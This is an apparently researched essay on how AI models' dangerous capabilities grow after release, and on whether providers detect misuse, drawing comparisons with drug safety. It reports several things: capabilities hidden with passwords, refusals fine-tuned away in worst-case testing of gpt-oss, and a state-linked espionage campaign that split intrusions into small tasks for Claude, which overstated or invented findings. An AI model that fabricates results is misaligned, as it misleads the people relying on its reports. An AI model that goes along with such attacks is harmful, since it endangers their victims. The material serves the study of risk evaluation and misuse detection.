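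More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. A model that advises on a laboratory procedure gets no such feedback until somebody does the experiment. So the risk of underestimating a model by giving it too few tokens is probably higher for hacking than for biology.

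Providers can also improve a model without giving it a new name. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

### Where scores level off

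*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) seems to contradict AISI. For models from every half-year period in the data, using more tokens brought diminishing gains in benchmark scores, and beyond some number of tokens the scores leveled off. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

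Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because AISI's finding also shows diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining 5 points takes 2 million extra tokens when the budget starts at 2 million, and 50 million extra when it starts at 50 million. The larger number may not deter an attacker if the last doubling costs another $10.

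The difference in methods may explain the plateaus themselves. AISI gave the same model more tokens and recorded what changed. Ruiloba Portilla grouped results by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best models in each group, so different groups could contain different models. A drop at the top end may mean that the models that use the most tokens are not the best ones. It does not show that a particular model would stop improving with more tokens.

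The tasks also differ, since Ruiloba Portilla mostly used question benchmarks, such as science exams and competition mathematics. Thinking longer gives a model no new information about an exam question it has misunderstood, but a model attacking a network can try a password and see whether it works. On most of the benchmarks, newer models could also use more tokens productively, which fits AISI's finding that older models leveled off sooner.

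AISI's results are therefore a better guide to hacking, while the plateaus are a better guide to tasks where a model cannot check its progress. But METR found almost no benefit from quadrupling Opus 4.5's budget on software tasks, where a model can usually check its progress by running its code. Even within programming, the effect of a larger budget seems to depend on the tasks and the model.

### Under-testing and later growth

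Most of these results show what a better test could have found on the day of release. Suppose a developer tests a model and it succeeds at some harmful task 10% of the time. With the best scaffold and the largest budget available that day, it would have succeeded 30% of the time. A year later, people have invented better methods, and the figure is 45%. The developer's number was too low by a factor of 4.5, which is the product of two others:

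4.5 = (30/10) × (45/30) = 3 × 1.5

The threefold error comes from under-testing, and the developer could have avoided it by spending more. Only the factor of 1.5 is growth after release. Both matter to someone who relies on the developer's test, but a regulator who relies on a record of the model's first year in use mainly has to worry about growth after release, as long as people who misused the model that year were already using the best methods. The 28 points in Starace's comparison and the 59% in AISI's are mostly evidence about under-testing.

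The two are hard to separate in practice because people adopt a good method at different times. If specialists can make a model succeed 30% of the time but most criminals achieve only 10%, misuse will succeed more often as the method spreads, even if nobody invents anything new.

Cheaper computing has a similar effect. If the cost of running an open-weight model fell by half in a year, people could afford twice as many tokens, which in AISI's illustration would add about 5 percentage points to the model's success rate. A rate of 30% would rise to 35%, so g would be about 1.2. A rate of 5% would rise to about 10%, so g would be about 2, which means the risk grows by a larger factor when the original result looked more reassuring.

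Nobody knows how fast this happens for a given model. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one group of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year. This estimate uses whichever model is cheapest at the time, so it includes the effect of better models and overstates how quickly an old one becomes cheaper to run.

Developers also have no obvious point at which to stop testing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, and warns that a technique discovered after release may show that the safeguards were insufficient. It leaves open how much elicitation is enough.

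### Old models with new methods

METR (2024) made an early attempt to follow one model, GPT-4, through successive improvements. It assembled 195 tasks, such as building a small website, repairing a server and answering research questions. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on about 5% of them in a simple scaffold. The version from June 2023 succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. Some of that training came before GPT-4 went on sale in March 2023, so only part of the improvement was growth after release. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may have made it look weaker than it was.

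METR then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold in steps that roughly followed its progress over the previous year. The final scaffold generated eight possible actions at each step and had a fine-tuned model choose among them. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a factor of about 1.3, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. The tasks were not particularly dangerous, and METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited paid service.

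Several groups have since used AI models to write better scaffolds. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and records of earlier scaffolds, work out why they had failed, and write new ones. A typical search tried about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. Lee and colleagues think this method became practical only around early 2026. One of the models they improved, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in October 2025, so this is close to a real retest. It also shows that a model's capabilities can grow after release when a newer, stronger model finds better ways to use it.

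*MemoHarness* (2026), *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) and *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describe similar searches. In each row of the table, the model's weights stay the same.

| Search | Tasks | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Work at a computer's command line | 28.3% | 37.6% | 1.33 |
| Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Work at a computer's command line | 62.9% | 76.4% | 1.21 |
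| *MemoHarness* | Work at a computer's command line | 72.2% | 80.6% | 1.12 |
| *MemoHarness* | Financial analysis | 60.0% | 76.7% | 1.28 |
| *Pistis Technical Report*, Pistis-27B-Agentic | Search tasks | 26.8% | 28.6% | 1.07 |
| *Task-CoEvolve*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Work at a computer's command line | 70.8% | 70.8% | 1.00 |

These factors are far below 10, and some probably still overestimate growth. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 command-line tasks to search for scaffolds and to score them, so the winning scaffolds may work better on those tasks than on other tasks. Their "before" figures come from a standard scaffold called Terminus 2. The best existing hand-built scaffold took Haiku to 35.5%, and the improvement over that is a factor of 1.06.

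*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) is the most informative retest. It covers open-weight models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and uses Lee and colleagues' method with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, writing the scaffolds. It also tests whether a better scaffold lets a model solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. The test compares the share of tasks a model solves on one attempt with the share it solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

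On LawBench, where a model must name the criminal charges that fit a case description, the new scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 25 points on a single attempt. Over 64 attempts, it raised the number of cases solved at least once only from 53 to 56 out of 100, as the model solved seven new cases but no longer solved four others. Most of what the scaffold added was already available to anyone willing to run the model repeatedly.

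So how much an attacker gains from a new scaffold depends on the kind of attack. Someone who can test an exploit on a private copy of the target could already have made 64 attempts and kept the one that worked. A better scaffold saves that person money but lets them do little that they couldn't do before. Someone who has only one chance before the victim notices gains much more. The result is encouraging for testers, because many attempts with an ordinary scaffold would have revealed most of what the new one could do on these tasks.

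That doesn't hold for every task. One question in the study asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold repeated the original question as its second search, so Qwen3-8B never found the page with the answer in 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for the name it had just learned, and the model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. By the rule of three, 128 failures put the 95% upper limit on the old chance of success at about 2.3%. The new scaffold raised it to 95%, about 41 times that limit. This was one of the 300 questions that Kim and colleagues used from this benchmark, and across all the hard ones, the share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by at most 2.4 percentage points. But an average can hide a large jump on a single task, which may matter more than the average if that task is dangerous.

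A third benchmark tests how well models operate simulated apps. On its hardest tasks, new scaffolds raised the share solved within 128 attempts from 83% to between 89% and 92%. The same model reached 92% with the old scaffold when the researchers set it to reason for longer, so a more thorough test could have revealed the whole improvement without any new method.

The new scaffolds did not always work elsewhere. When Kim and colleagues tried the one that had done well on LawBench on three other kinds of text, its solve rate over 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the old scaffold's. It wrote several answers where only one was allowed. Moving a scaffold to another model went better. The one from *Pistis Technical Report* raised GPT-5.5's score by 4.0 points, more than it had raised the score of the model it was designed for.

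Fine-tuning is harder to assess. People keep making new versions of old open-weight models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists 143 built on Mistral-7B-v0.3 among the models it newly evaluated. But these versions serve many purposes, and few of their makers were trying to maximize the model's performance on a dangerous task. Some developers have fine-tuned a model for that purpose before release, as a worst-case test.

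Retests are scarce partly because providers shut down hosted models. When METR (2026) updated its tasks and software, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available. The new estimates were mostly within the old margins of error, but the tasks had changed too, so this was a check on METR's measurements more than a test of new methods. Nobody can misuse a model that its provider has shut down, so the missing retests matter most for open-weight models, which are still available to anyone.

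A proper measurement would test the same weights with the best methods known at release and again with the best known a year or two later, on tasks close to real misuse. It would report single attempts and many attempts separately. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks would cost about $10,000 per scaffold. Until someone does this, we have only the existing retests. They suggest that when a model already completes a fair share of ordinary tasks, its average success on them grows by less than a factor of two in a year. They give no such figure for tasks the model has never completed.

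## Whether that growth can be bounded before release

In early trials, drug companies often give small groups of volunteers rising doses until the side effects become too severe. Doctors who later prescribe lower doses stay within the tested range. If AI developers could find the highest level of capability that anyone will ever get out of a model, they could test the model at that level, the equivalent of a maximum dose.

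Such a ceiling would be more useful than a limit on growth per period, which compounds. Suppose attempts at some kind of misuse succeed 5% of the time with today's methods, and the developer has shown that no method could raise this above 30%. The growth limit g is then 6 for the model's whole life. With 1 attempt per 100,000 uses, as in the earlier example, 10 million uses would produce at most about 30 harmful events on average, whether in the first year or the fifth. The number of attempts could still grow, since the ceiling limits only their chance of success.

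### What thousands of other models reached

People who download an open-weight model often train it further, and their results show how much models with similar starting points have improved. Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin and colleagues studied about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They measured each model's starting point by its pretraining compute, the computing used in the first and usually most expensive stage of training. For each of six benchmarks, they looked for a curve that 98% of the models with a given pretraining compute would score below.

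Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve near the top of the data, rather than through the middle as in ordinary curve fitting. They set a penalty of 0.98 for each point a model scored above the curve and 0.02 for each point it scored below. The total penalty is smallest when 2% of the models are above the curve, because raising it further would add more penalty for the models below than it would remove for those above. They also required the curve to rise with compute and then level off. At 10²⁴ operations, it gives 54% for the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems and 56% for MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many academic subjects.

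To test whether the curve holds over time, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. If nothing had changed, 98% of the newer models should have scored below the old curve. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that. On mathematics, and to a lesser extent on following instructions, more of the newer models scored above the curve than expected. The curve also held for most tasks on about 2,400 models that were missing from the public leaderboard used for the original data, including some released as late as March 2026. Mathematics was again the main exception.

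A 2-point error can double the number of models that pass the supposed limit, as when 4% of new models beat the curve instead of 2%.

A developer could use this curve to estimate a ceiling for its own model, but the ceiling would not be a true maximum, because 2% of models score above the curve by design. Zhang and colleagues chose a percentile because outliers turned up in every model family. Someone planning misuse would look for the best version of a model, which may be one of those outliers. If a base model is unusually good for its compute, many of its versions may score above the curve.

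The curve also reflects only what people have tried, and they seldom had misuse in mind. All the scores come from one standard test procedure without scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the whole curve. Researchers would notice this when too many models in the next period scored above the old curve, but by then people would already have those models.

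### Exams and mathematics problems

The gain from further training depends on the task. Before further training, base models already scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following.

Zhang and colleagues also compared models by size. Among models with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the estimated 98th percentile in mathematics rose from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest, and on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of the rise came from developers pretraining the later models on more and better text, so no single model improved by that much. When Zhang and colleagues compared newer models by pretraining compute instead of size, the mathematics curve rose mainly for those pretrained with the most compute.

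A model can get better at reasoning with practice, though it cannot work out a fact it has never read. Developers provide the practice through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics.

Much of what a novice would need to make a biological weapon is knowledge, so a model that lacks it at release may be hard to improve in this area without new material. Hacking is more like mathematics, because it is clear whether an exploit works. Maier reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot found its models became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it trained them further after pretraining.

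The division is rough, because finding out why a laboratory experiment failed takes both reasoning and knowledge, and two of the four benchmarks with stable curves mainly test reasoning. Developers may simply have worked harder on mathematics, and if so, someone could do the same for another skill.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can also test directly how far a model's capabilities could grow by trying what an attacker would try. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

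They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and largely preserved its other abilities. For biology, they then used reinforcement learning to train it to answer questions with a web browser. Some questions required it to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

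The model improved mostly in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one biology test and lower on the others, and it fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. The hacking practice raised the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

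These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High risk level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and found that on most biology tests at least one of them scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become.

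So the ceiling was partly relative to what people could already use. That avoids having to find an absolute maximum, but as Wallace and colleagues point out, a series of releases could each add a little and together add a lot. They did not say how far o3 was below the High level. In July 2025 OpenAI had started treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the distance may have been small.

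The test's results also depend on the methods available at the time. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They tried several other ways to improve the model's hacking, such as having it propose several actions and choose among them, and none added more than 4 percentage points. But a better scaffold might have prevented many of the failures they saw, such as giving up on a promising approach too early or wasting time on slow commands. Automated searches for better scaffolds became practical only in 2026, and have since helped the smaller gpt-oss model.

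Even without new methods, an attacker could make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level challenges if given 367 attempts at each. They thought that needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to attack a live system unnoticed, but would be feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws.

### How much testing is enough

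OpenAI's million-dollar attacker is one way to decide when to stop testing. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind similarly aims to find out what a model can do when testers put in about as much effort as a motivated attacker would. The paper finds "no clear boundary" to elicitation, so testers could put in more effort than any attacker would, but Google DeepMind considers this probably too cautious and a poor use of resources.

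Stopping too early can produce a large error. Google DeepMind cites researchers who used tools, room to reason and other techniques to raise models' scores on a hacking benchmark up to 20-fold. If a developer had tested such a model without tools, a tenfold safety margin would already have been too small at release.

Some companies have promised to match their testing effort to the resources of the attackers they worry about. Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks on this commitment and gave one company 75%, but they wanted more detail on the resources it assumed those attackers would have. Unless a company states the budget and skills it assumes, outsiders cannot check whether its testing matches them.

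Testing that only matches today's attackers does not account for later methods. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It suggests that testers who cannot get close to a model's ceiling can instead extrapolate to it from past improvements in elicitation. The paper also warns that methods change too quickly for a fixed set of rules on sufficient testing. Extrapolation requires knowing how fast methods improve, so testers still have to estimate g.

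Others would set stricter limits to allow for the error. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer could argue before release that a model lacks a dangerous hacking ability. It recommends conservative thresholds in case the testers missed something, and independent reviewers who read the test transcripts. Reviewers can spot obvious testing mistakes in the transcripts, but they can't tell how much a future method would add to the model's ability.

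### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Researchers can check elicitation methods by using them on a model whose abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered all of it, and could also recover abilities locked with a different password. When the researchers could grade the model's answers but had no good answers to show it, reinforcement learning still often worked, though less reliably.

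In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the abilities harder to recover by using circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. Better prompts still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on programming tasks.

A developer that tests a model only with prompts may therefore miss much of what it can do, and fine-tuning is the safer method. But these researchers could enter the password and see the full score, so they knew when they had recovered everything. Nobody testing a new model knows its full score. The researchers were also looking for abilities that earlier training had already produced, while later users may train a model to do things it could not do before.

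### The dispute over untapped ability

Researchers disagree about how much ability remains undiscovered in current models. Some think the amount has shrunk, or at least stopped growing, because developers now do so much reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming that they have already brought out most of what users would otherwise have discovered. Other tasks are hard for a model to practice because software cannot check the results. For those, a cautious tester could assume that better methods would raise the model's performance to the level it reaches on tasks it has practiced.

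Others reply that companies replace their models too quickly for anyone to know how far their capabilities could grow. Thousands of researchers spent years getting the most out of BERT, a language model from 2018, and no recent model has been worked on for that long. The first public reasoning models appeared only in late 2024, and other equally important methods may still be undiscovered. On this view, nobody can rule out, for instance, that a strong team with four years and a tenth of a current model's pretraining compute could get that model to do nearly all of today's AI research.

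Existing retests of older models support the first side, since new scaffolds less than doubled average success on ordinary tasks in a year. Moonshot's two latest models support the second. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, appears to have the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and to differ mainly in its later training. In Moonshot's tests of how well its models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and one version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%, or 2.7 times as many (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

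OpenAI's researchers had gained almost nothing from training on 264 hacking challenges, while Moonshot used reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The comparison is loose because the two companies used different tests and models. Still, a developer that gains little from narrow training cannot conclude that broad training would also fail.

Each side may be right about the kind of effort it has in mind. A better scaffold costs its user little, but few outsiders could repeat what Moonshot did. With enough money, someone could turn an open model's weights into a far more capable model, but they could probably also train a new one from scratch. A ceiling therefore makes sense only for a stated budget, and it has to rise as computing gets cheaper.

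### Keeping dangerous material out of training

Developers can also try to limit how much a model's capabilities can grow after release by changing what it learns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts an ability as truly removed only if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Methods that train a finished model to forget or refuse fall well short of this standard, since people can usually undo them with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

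In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of all documents. On questions about dual-use biology, this model did no better than chance when it had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. It showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

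They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted this attack after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and the attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost something like $100 to rent. The attacker in OpenAI's test had about 10,000 times as much to spend, and the experiment doesn't show whether the filtered models would resist an attack with that budget.

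A model that never saw the material meets Google DeepMind's standard almost by definition. But if the model is good at biology in general, it may still need little training to gain the missing ability.

An attacker who has the right documents may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models 1,000 questions, each accompanied by the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the models did well. Circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find such documents could read them themselves, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring for a stronger model that can combine information from many papers.

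Developers may be able to make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text, which stood in for dangerous material, and periodically interrupted pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. For models with 1 billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as it did after filtering alone.

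Removing only some of the hazardous training data may achieve little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous biology data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker likewise may not quickly gain much by adding the data back.

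*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that most leading developers already do some basic filtering, but there is little public evidence on how well it works for the largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that in Rathi and Radford's tests, filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. The largest model they tested had 1.8 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a filter may have to catch more of the dangerous text to have the same effect on larger models, because they learn more from each example. A model might also learn a dangerous ability from harmless text.

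Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the DNA model's training data. Other researchers later fine-tuned the model on such genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how close they came to undoing the filter's effect, because nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

### Hacking data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

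Hacking skills are harder to remove from a model than biology knowledge because defenders and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. Moonshot had not set out to teach its models to hack, but it traced the ability to security-related text in the data it used between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning itself. For the public release of K3.1 Pro, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

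The version that scored 90.5% on the exploit test was the one Moonshot trained without these cuts. The released model solved 81.0%, still more than twice K3's share. It fails about twice as often as the version without the cuts, but an attacker with ten such flaws could still expect to exploit about eight instead of nine. Maier calls the effect modest and welcomes the comparison as rare and worth having.

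Moonshot measured the model as released, before anyone had fine-tuned it on security tasks. Because K3.1 Pro kept its general programming skill, the lost ability may take little fine-tuning to restore. The test also gave the model the program's source code and a short hint, so the knowledge Moonshot removed may have mattered less than the ability to work through the problem, which the model gained from programming practice.

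Like OpenAI, Moonshot justified the release by comparing its model with others. It did not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and it described K3.1 Pro as weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. By its own count, a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, Constantin reported.

A limit of this kind rises with every release. K3 had raised the standard for open-weight models a few months earlier. NIST, the US standards agency, published tests in which K3 scored 32% on another exploit benchmark and beat GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026. A closed model can also be less dangerous than an open-weight model with the same score, because its provider can watch how people use it and cut them off.

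## Whether monitoring detects deliberate misuse

A provider can cut off someone who misuses a hosted model only after it notices the misuse. Drug regulators rely mainly on patients and doctors to notice harm and report it. Patients and doctors generally want the harm to stop, but they usually do not report it.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched for drug reactions much more intensively than usual, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

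Doctors do not reliably report serious reactions either. In general practice, studies that compared the two found that 95% of all reactions and 80% of the more serious ones went unreported. In most of the hospital studies, 95% of serious reactions went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that makes the skin peel off in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and doctors reported 4% of them to the national program. Reporting was much better at an Australian hospital, which had reports for 72% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

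If doctors report 6% of cases, a regulator who waits for three reports, the minimum that Evans and colleagues set for a signal, will on average wait until 50 cases have occurred. The average would be about 17 cases if doctors reported 18% of them, and 150 if they reported 2%.

Drug surveillance can work despite under-reporting because the proportional reporting ratio compares shares of reports, not totals. If doctors under-report all drugs and reactions about equally, the ratio hardly changes. Their under-reporting isn't quite equal, but few doctors are trying to keep a particular reaction out of the database.

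### Users who hide the harm

People who deliberately misuse an AI model do not want to report it, and their victims may not know that a model was involved. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), more than 4,700 of these profiles talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A customer who felt cheated could have complained about the app but would have had no reason to name Claude.

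Some victims of hacking learn of an intrusion only when an AI company tells them. OpenAI has alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity linked to its models (Ruberry, 2026, *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*).

With deliberate misuse, the share of cases that come to light also stops being roughly constant because people, unlike drug reactions, can adapt to avoid detection. Someone who finds a better way to misuse a model may also find a better way to hide it, so reports can fall while harm rises.

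### What the provider of a hosted model can see

Providers of hosted models can look at how people use them, so they don't have to wait for someone to report misuse. Software called a classifier checks requests and answers for signs of prohibited use, and blocks some of them. Investigators then examine suspicious accounts, look for others that the same people control, and decide whether to ban them. Some companies publish threat reports on the most important cases.

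Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, which it found through automated safeguards and investigations. Investigators can also search without waiting for an alert. In one such search, staff reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped to make a weapon.

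Monitoring can reveal dangerous work before it hurts anyone. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover such programs from public sources and recovered hardware, often after somebody had used the weapon. In this case, Anthropic saw an attempt at misuse and some evidence of how close it came to succeeding, both of which are relevant to the hazard rate.

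However, a company can see a request without knowing its purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a gray zone of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The company says a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees falls into this zone. Classifiers that treated all such requests as suspect would interrupt many ordinary users.

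The same problem is more dangerous in biology. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Its biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a highly technical user's intent, and that providers will also need to verify who their users are and keep enough data to investigate them. Keeping that data reduces privacy, so some customers are reluctant to allow it.

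Account bans don't always last. In May 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts behind one platform serving virologists, and the operator was back within days. A ban removes only one means of access, unlike a drug withdrawal, which removes the tablet from every pharmacy.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a provider detecting deliberate misuse. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a hacking operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers had broken into a handful of them.

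The attackers had built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, without changing Claude's weights. The scaffold divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, and tracked the results across sessions. It relied mostly on open-source security tools.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in, or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

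Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the speed and volume of requests, which reached several per second at the peak, but gave no formula. The figure doesn't measure how much of that work succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

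Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and informing victims and authorities, and published a report in November. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the attackers went unnoticed.

Security specialists disputed how much the case proved. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticized Anthropic for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organizations need to check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. Information Age quoted a critic who accepted that AI would let attackers work on a larger scale, but wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont tried to replicate the attack, found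 that a bug kept it from working, and saw no reason to panic.

Who could confirm the attack matters more here than whether it was new. A doctor who suspects that a drug is causing harm can report it to the regulator without asking the manufacturer, and an independent researcher can later examine the patients' records. In this case the main evidence was in Anthropic's own logs. The company had some reason to publicize its investigators' success and some reason to avoid publicizing an attack that its product had helped to carry out. Neither motive shows that the account is wrong. Anthropic reported in 2026 that criminals, activists and other state-linked groups had since adopted similar methods, but that is also the company's own observation.

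### Two influence operations

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated their severity at 4 and 5 on a scale that goes up to 6, and that this was the first time OpenAI had reported campaigns it considered high-impact.

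The Russian operators ran a supposed research center in Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials denied them. The center's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for and seem to have written much of its published research themselves.

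Outsiders had noticed some of the false claims, but the articles alone would have given them little reason to suspect ChatGPT. OpenAI could see more because the operators also used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), these reports provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI's records linked harms that had looked unrelated from outside.

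The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, counting republications, in about a dozen outlets. Editors at those outlets accepted the articles without realizing that the journalists did not exist. The earliest article OpenAI found appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, so the campaign had been running for more than a year when OpenAI publicly described it, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start.

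### What threat reports leave out

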